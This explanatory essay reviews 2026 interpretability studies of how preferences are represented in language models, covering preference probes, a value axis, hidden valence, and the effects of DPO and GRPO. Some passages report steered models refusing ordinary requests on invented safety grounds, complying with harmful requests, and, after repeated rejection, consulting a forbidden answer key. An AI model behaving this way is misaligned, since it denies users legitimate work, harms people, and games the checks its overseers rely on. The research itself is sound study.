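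The tendency should also appear when nobody asks about it. In a long job that included both kinds of work, a model that prefers metaphors might start with them, spend more effort on them, or suggest adding more, even though its instructions treated the two equally. If it did so in a school lesson, an advertising campaign and a computer game, the cause could not be a habit of answering preference questions, but it might still be a habit of writing metaphors. The experimenter would therefore also need cases where the model had to take an unfamiliar action to get to write them. Researchers who can read a model's activations can also check whether the same internal signal influences both its stated choices and its unprompted work.

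## Where preferences sit in a language model and which training stage puts them there

A model's choices alone cannot fully distinguish a preference from a habit of answering a certain way, so researchers have also looked inside the models. If a model prefers one outcome to another, some internal signal should differ between the two, and changing that signal should change the choice. Finding such a signal would not show which training stage produced it. A base model may have to represent what people like in order to predict what they write, but that information need not affect the model's choices. Several experiments from 2026 examine what these signals do, and some compare models before and after post-training.

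### Reading a preference before the choice

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a preference signal in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model pairs of tasks, including mathematics problems, stories and harmful requests, and had it choose which to do. From the choices they fitted a utility, μ, for each task. They then showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the activations at the end of the prompt:

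μ̂ = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, and training sets w and b. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, which the researchers call the preference vector.

On tasks outside its training set, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left out a whole topic at a time, such as coding, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

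The probe might only be recognising the kind of task. If a model usually picks stories over bribery schemes, a probe could rank the two just by telling them apart. As a baseline, the researchers trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate network that summarises what a text is about. This second probe predicted the utilities less well, especially for unfamiliar topics. However, the encoder is much smaller than either model, so it may have summarised the tasks less well.

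Tests that keep the task fixed are more convincing. The researchers gave the models a ten-sentence description of a character and changed one sentence, for example from saying the character was fascinated by talks about AI to saying they were bored by them. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the task that matched the changed sentence moved more in the probe's ranking than any of the other 49 tasks.

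To test whether the signal affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to Gemma's activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other task's. At a strength of 6 per cent of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99 per cent of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1 per cent. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers settled on this range of strengths after seeing some of the results, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. The same method had no comparable effect on Qwen, so the evidence that the signal can control choices comes from one model.

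The vector affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it throughout a conversation raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent, and adding it sometimes made the model refuse work on the grounds that the work was beneath the model. Subtracting it made the model refuse some ordinary requests on invented safety grounds. The vector seems to encode a general favourable or unfavourable attitude rather than a list of favourite tasks.

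### The same signal in a cruel character

A prompt can make a model play a character with very different tastes. Gilg and colleagues had both models play Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and inserted a compliant answer to each request. They then read the probe at the end of each answer.

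The probe scored the harmless version higher by an average of 4.52 when Gemma had no character to play, but scored the harmful version higher by 1.15 when Gemma played Kross. A probe on the text encoder scored the harmless version higher in both cases, by 3.23 and 1.01, so the reversal in Gemma probably reflects more than the wording of the conversation. But the scores reversed only in Gemma after the answer. At the end of the request, and at both points in Qwen, the gap narrowed without reversing.

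The researchers also tested whether a probe trained on the default assistant could predict the preferences of six other characters, including a mathematician and a slacker. For each character, the probe predicted preferences better than assuming that the character shared the assistant's. The utilities of one character, Kross, had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities and +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The probe therefore accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in his preferences.

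Steering also worked for all the characters. The researchers could make Kross choose a harmless task by boosting that task's words with the vector, which suggests the vector does more than make the model follow its character prompt more closely. But in open-ended conversation, the same vector made him more cruel. The characters seem to share part of a mechanism for marking things as good, but apply it to different things.

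### A signal for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something closer to the value of a state in reinforcement learning, which is the expected future reward. They wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They took the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule and compared Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the point where the paragraph satisfied it. The average difference is a direction they call the value axis.

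Outside the game, activations on mathematics problems also lay higher on the axis when the model was confident of its answer, and they fell just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Pushing the activations up the axis made the model change its approach less often, and pushing them down made it do so more often. Working code also scored higher on the axis than the same code with its lines shuffled or with bugs in it.

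The researchers then gave models an artificial preference using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training that raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. They trained 50 models to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. That word scored highest on the value axis in 21 per cent of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2 per cent afterwards. Its score also rose when it appeared in an ordinary sentence, by about 25 times as much as the scores of words the model had not learned to prefer.

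This preference affected unrelated work. When the researchers asked 20 of the models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs with more comments when they had to use it.

Still, the value axis does not seem to make the models pick the word. Raising an option's value in the list did not make a model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis represents confidence in what the model is doing rather than how desirable the word is. A model can learn that saying "grapefruit" counts as success without the axis showing a liking for grapefruit while the model considers the options. The preference vector in Gemma is closer to a preference in the sense used here, because changing it for one option changes the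 choice.

### Two zones with a hidden difference

The word experiment shows that training can raise the value of an answer. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, instead attached a positive or negative internal state to something meaningless and observed what the model chose. To find a direction for valence, which is how good or bad a state is, they averaged a model's activations over short passages about contentment, relief, serenity or absorbed work, and subtracted the average over passages about distress, frustration, weariness or dread. They also removed patterns common in neutral passages.

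In the simplest version of the experiment, they steered the model along this direction while it described one of two zones. But steering also changed the descriptions. A negatively steered model wrote of flickering lights and crushing silence, so it could later avoid that zone merely because of what it had written. The main version removes this explanation:

1. The model visits two zones with arbitrary names, such as K7 and M2, six times each. It writes a few sentences about every visit, without any steering.
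2. The researchers have the model read the finished conversation again, and steer it only during the passages about one of the zones, chosen at random. The words stay exactly the same.
3. They switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

The steering can still have an effect because a language model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them to produce later tokens. The conditions differ only in these stored results, called the key–value cache.

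Berg and Kaiser measure the choice by a margin,

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone).

In one conversation with the model OLMo-2-32B, m was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with positive steering. If the two names were the only possible answers, the probability of choosing the steered zone would rise from about 86 to 97 per cent. Stronger positive steering generally increased the margin, and negative steering reduced it. When the researchers asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed, as expected if the model was responding to something good or bad about the zone.

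The effect was robust in all seven models except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. In the other five, random directions and directions for contrasts such as indoor and outdoor had smaller effects. The experimenters decided which zone would seem good, so the preference for K7 over M2 came from them. The tendency to choose whatever the steering had marked as good did not come from the prompt, which makes it a better candidate for a standing preference, but so far it has appeared only in choices between arbitrary labels.

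It is also unclear whether the steering marks the zone as good or acts as a memory of the model's own good state. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the conversations so that a person called Maya visited the zones. In the three models they tested, steering her visits changed the model's choice almost exactly as much as steering the model's own visits. When both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's own visits counted somewhat more. The model's predictions for Sam, who had visited neither zone, also shifted towards the positively steered one. So the steering seems mainly to make the zone look good to anyone. That can influence a choice, but it gives little reason to think the model is looking after its own state.

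In a separate experiment, OLMo-2-32B had a tool that removed steering from its next response, but it was not told what the steering did. It used the tool in about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, 7 per cent under random steering, and 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering. It did not seek out positive steering more often than it used the same tool when unsteered. The higher use under negative steering is closer to the model acting on its own state, but steering was active while the model wrote, so it may have reacted to its own gloomier text.

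### What preference training added

OLMo's developers released saved versions of the model from several stages of training, which let Berg and Kaiser study when hidden valence begins to affect choices. They compared the base model with versions saved after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning. They gave each version the same conversations, which the finished model had written.

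In the base model, the hidden state had almost no effect on the choice. The effect was still small after supervised fine-tuning, grew to roughly its final size during DPO, and shrank slightly in the last stage. But the direction for valence hardly changed between the base model and the finished model, with a similarity of 0.995 on a scale where 1 means identical. Apparently, text prediction produced the distinction between good and bad states, and DPO then connected it to choice.

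This finding rests on one base model. A less interesting explanation is that the model did not treat the final question as a choice. Openly pleasant or unpleasant descriptions barely affected its answer either, although any reader could have used them. The measure compares the probabilities of the two names, so the model did not need to answer in the right format. But a base model may still have little basis for predicting that an assistant would name the nicer zone.

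Other models provide some evidence for each half of the finding. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg on 25 models, in which a direction related to pain was about as clear in base models as in post-trained ones. Jiang and colleagues found that the post-trained Qwen3-8B started from a low value on politically sensitive questions and a high value on narrowly specified tasks, such as extracting a figure from a text, while the base model did not show this pattern. Jiang and colleagues did not study which stage of training creates the value axis itself.

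These results suggest that learning to predict text is enough for a model to represent good and bad, and that post-training largely determines how this representation affects an assistant's behaviour. They do not rule out preferences in base models, because none of the experiments gave a base model a choice in a form that suits a text predictor.

### Putting opinions in and taking them out

If post-training gives a model its preferences, the training method should matter as well as the examples. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three base models from different families. They used survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often answered differently. They varied the share of training answers that matched each group so they could compare the mixture a model learned from with the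 opinions it expressed.

Every model first went through supervised fine-tuning. Some then went through DPO, some through GRPO, and some through both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers and rewards the better ones. On questions like those in training, all five training routes exaggerated the mixture of views in the training data. For example, a model trained on a 70 per cent Democratic mixture might side with Democrats on 90 per cent of questions. When models reasoned before answering, their opinions stayed much closer to the mixture.

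The researchers also trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different political leanings and tried to bring them back to an even balance:

| Training route | Exaggeration of the mixture | Removing an existing leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then more fine-tuning | Strong (after one round) | A roughly balanced mixture is enough |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | Strong | A strong leaning needs a clear majority of opposing answers |
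| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | Weak | Similar to DPO, but the most extreme leanings can remain |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | Weakest | Some leanings remain whatever the mixture |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | Strong | Some leanings remain whatever the mixture |

Earlier training thus leaves traces that a balanced set of examples may not remove. Two models can also express similar opinions that differ in how hard they are to change. The researchers could generally change a model's answers more easily if an earlier training stage had left them neutral or leaning the other way.

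The models' leanings also shifted in the same direction on questions that training had not covered, though by less. A smaller model trained on a biased model's work on other tasks picked up the bias too, even though that work included no explicit opinion questions. The bias must therefore have left some trace in that work.

This goes further than the word experiment, where the researchers trained a single arbitrary choice. But Liu and colleagues measured survey answers, and a model can reliably give Democratic answers without trying to bring about anything Democrats want. Their results show how post-training changes the opinions a model expresses, but they don't show how a model comes to favour some outcomes over others.

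### When steering works but the model does not rely on it

Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but it doesn't show what the direction represents or whether the model uses it when nobody intervenes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both questions in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, using mazes written as text. At a fixed point in each maze, a wind carries the model onto a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, a message announces the destination in advance.

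A direction in the model separated good outcomes from bad ones. It worked almost equally well whether the maze score appeared as a number or as a sentence, so it does not depend on a particular wording. If the direction measured only how good the outcome was, a 15-point win should also have the same value along it whether or not the model had expected to win.

The direction distinguished good outcomes from bad ones less well when they were unannounced. The researchers fitted it on announced outcomes and measured the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen good outcome above a bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, the figure was 0.83 for announced outcomes but only 0.58 for unannounced ones, although the model had just read its score in both cases. When they replaced a good announcement with a bad one in the record of a finished run, the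 signal after the event reversed. Changing the report of where the wind had taken the model made much less difference.

This rules out the simplest reading, that the direction records only how good the outcome was. The direction could still be related to valence, because people also react differently to expected and unexpected gains.

The second problem is more serious for claims about preferences. Steering Qwen3-4B along the direction changed 3.8 per cent of its moves, compared with at most 1 per cent for random directions, while a bad announcement changed about 41 per cent. Removing the direction barely reduced the difference between the model's moves after good and bad announcements, from 0.313 to 0.303. The difference should have fallen much more if the announcements' effect passed through the direction.

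Li and colleagues studied a different direction from the other teams, so their results do not refute the findings on Gemma or OLMo. Gemma's choices follow the preference vector when researchers steer the model along it, and OLMo's follow a valence that researchers inject. But the same question applies to these findings, because neither shows how much the models' choices depend on those signals when researchers don't intervene.

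States that arise naturally also tend to affect behaviour less than steering does. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, steering along the pain direction made models choose harmful options in 25 to 75 per cent of trials, whereas conversations that activated the direction naturally never did. But in their own preliminary experiment without steering, when they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, the model expressed more frustration and looked at a forbidden answer key more often, by 38 percentage points. This suggests that ordinary events in a conversation can affect behaviour through such states, though rejection could also encourage cheating in other ways.

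Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mazes with reinforcement learning. Removing the direction at three places in the network reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements by 2 per cent before this training and by 19 per cent after it. The training had made the model rely more on a signal it already had. This resembles what Berg and Kaiser found for DPO, but the model in the maze study had already been through post-training, so the result provides no evidence about base models.

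### Many characters and one assistant

One account of these results is that a base model learns to imitate many characters, and post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. In a 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of characters, and Murray Shanahan and two colleagues developed the comparison with role play in 2023. In 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed a version called the persona selection model. On this account, an assistant's preferences belong to the character, much as the wish to go home belongs to the sailor when a base model continues a sailor's letter.

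The account explains why a direction for valence exists before post-training, since a model must distinguish good states from bad ones to write about any character. It also fits the finding that Gemma uses the same preference vector for the assistant and for Damien Kross. If training picks out a type of person and brings along that person's other opinions, political leanings should spread to new questions, as Liu and colleagues found.

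The change during DPO is harder to interpret because Berg and Kaiser's comparison fits two explanations. DPO may have built the link between valence and choice, or base models may already contain characters who act on what they like, and DPO only selected one. Experimenters could test this by replacing the instructions with a story about a traveller who always returns to the place she liked best. Given this story, a base model should respond to hidden valence if DPO only selected a character, but not if DPO built the link.

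Other results suggest that training can do more than select an existing character. A base model is unlikely to have contained a character for each of the 50 arbitrary words that Jiang and colleagues' models learned to prefer. Gilg and colleagues also trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, which put the character partly in the weights as well as in a prompt. A probe trained on the assistant then failed to predict the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10), and a probe trained on the sadist failed to predict the assistant's (+0.05). That training may have built a partly separate set of preferences. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, the assistant's probe also predicted the preferences of all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. The two studies differ in model, size and training method, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

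Some people suspect that a single underlying agent, often nicknamed the Shoggoth, plays all of a model's characters and has its own preferences. If so, probes trained on different characters might pick up the same hidden preferences. Gilg and colleagues found that each probe's predictions were skewed towards the preferences of the character it was trained on. After they adjusted for the preferences of the character being tested, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training character's preferences and at 0.29 with the assistant's. The assistant was no more central than several other characters. This is evidence against a hidden agent that resembles the assistant, but linear probes on a few characters could miss one that is harder to detect.

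If preferences belong to characters, the assistant's choices in Gemma count as standing preferences only while the model keeps playing the assistant. A single paragraph about Damien Kross was enough to replace many of those choices.

### Whether these signals take part in planning

A signal for how good something is becomes part of planning when a system applies it to future states it has worked out itself. None of these studies traces that process. Gemma chose between two tasks described in the prompt, and OLMo chose between zones it had already read about, so neither had to work out where an action would lead.

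To test whether the preference vector takes part in planning, researchers could give Gemma a problem in which two first steps seem equally attractive but lead, several steps later, to tasks it values differently. If it does, the vector should reflect that difference before Gemma takes the first step. Changing how much Gemma values the later task should then change which first step it takes, much as editing a stored route changed where the Sokoban agent went.

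The value axis comes closer to planning, because low value makes a model abandon its current approach and try another. Deciding whether to continue is a useful part of solving a long problem. But the axis tracks how the current attempt is going, and a model can detect that an attempt is failing without having compared approaches beforehand.

After reinforcement learning, the direction in the maze study also came to resemble the values that a model-free learner stores for rooms in the ring, which reflect later reward but can guide the learner without any planning. Before reinforcement learning, the direction added only about 3 per cent to the variation explained by a prediction of how much reward remained in the maze. Afterwards it added 38 per cent.
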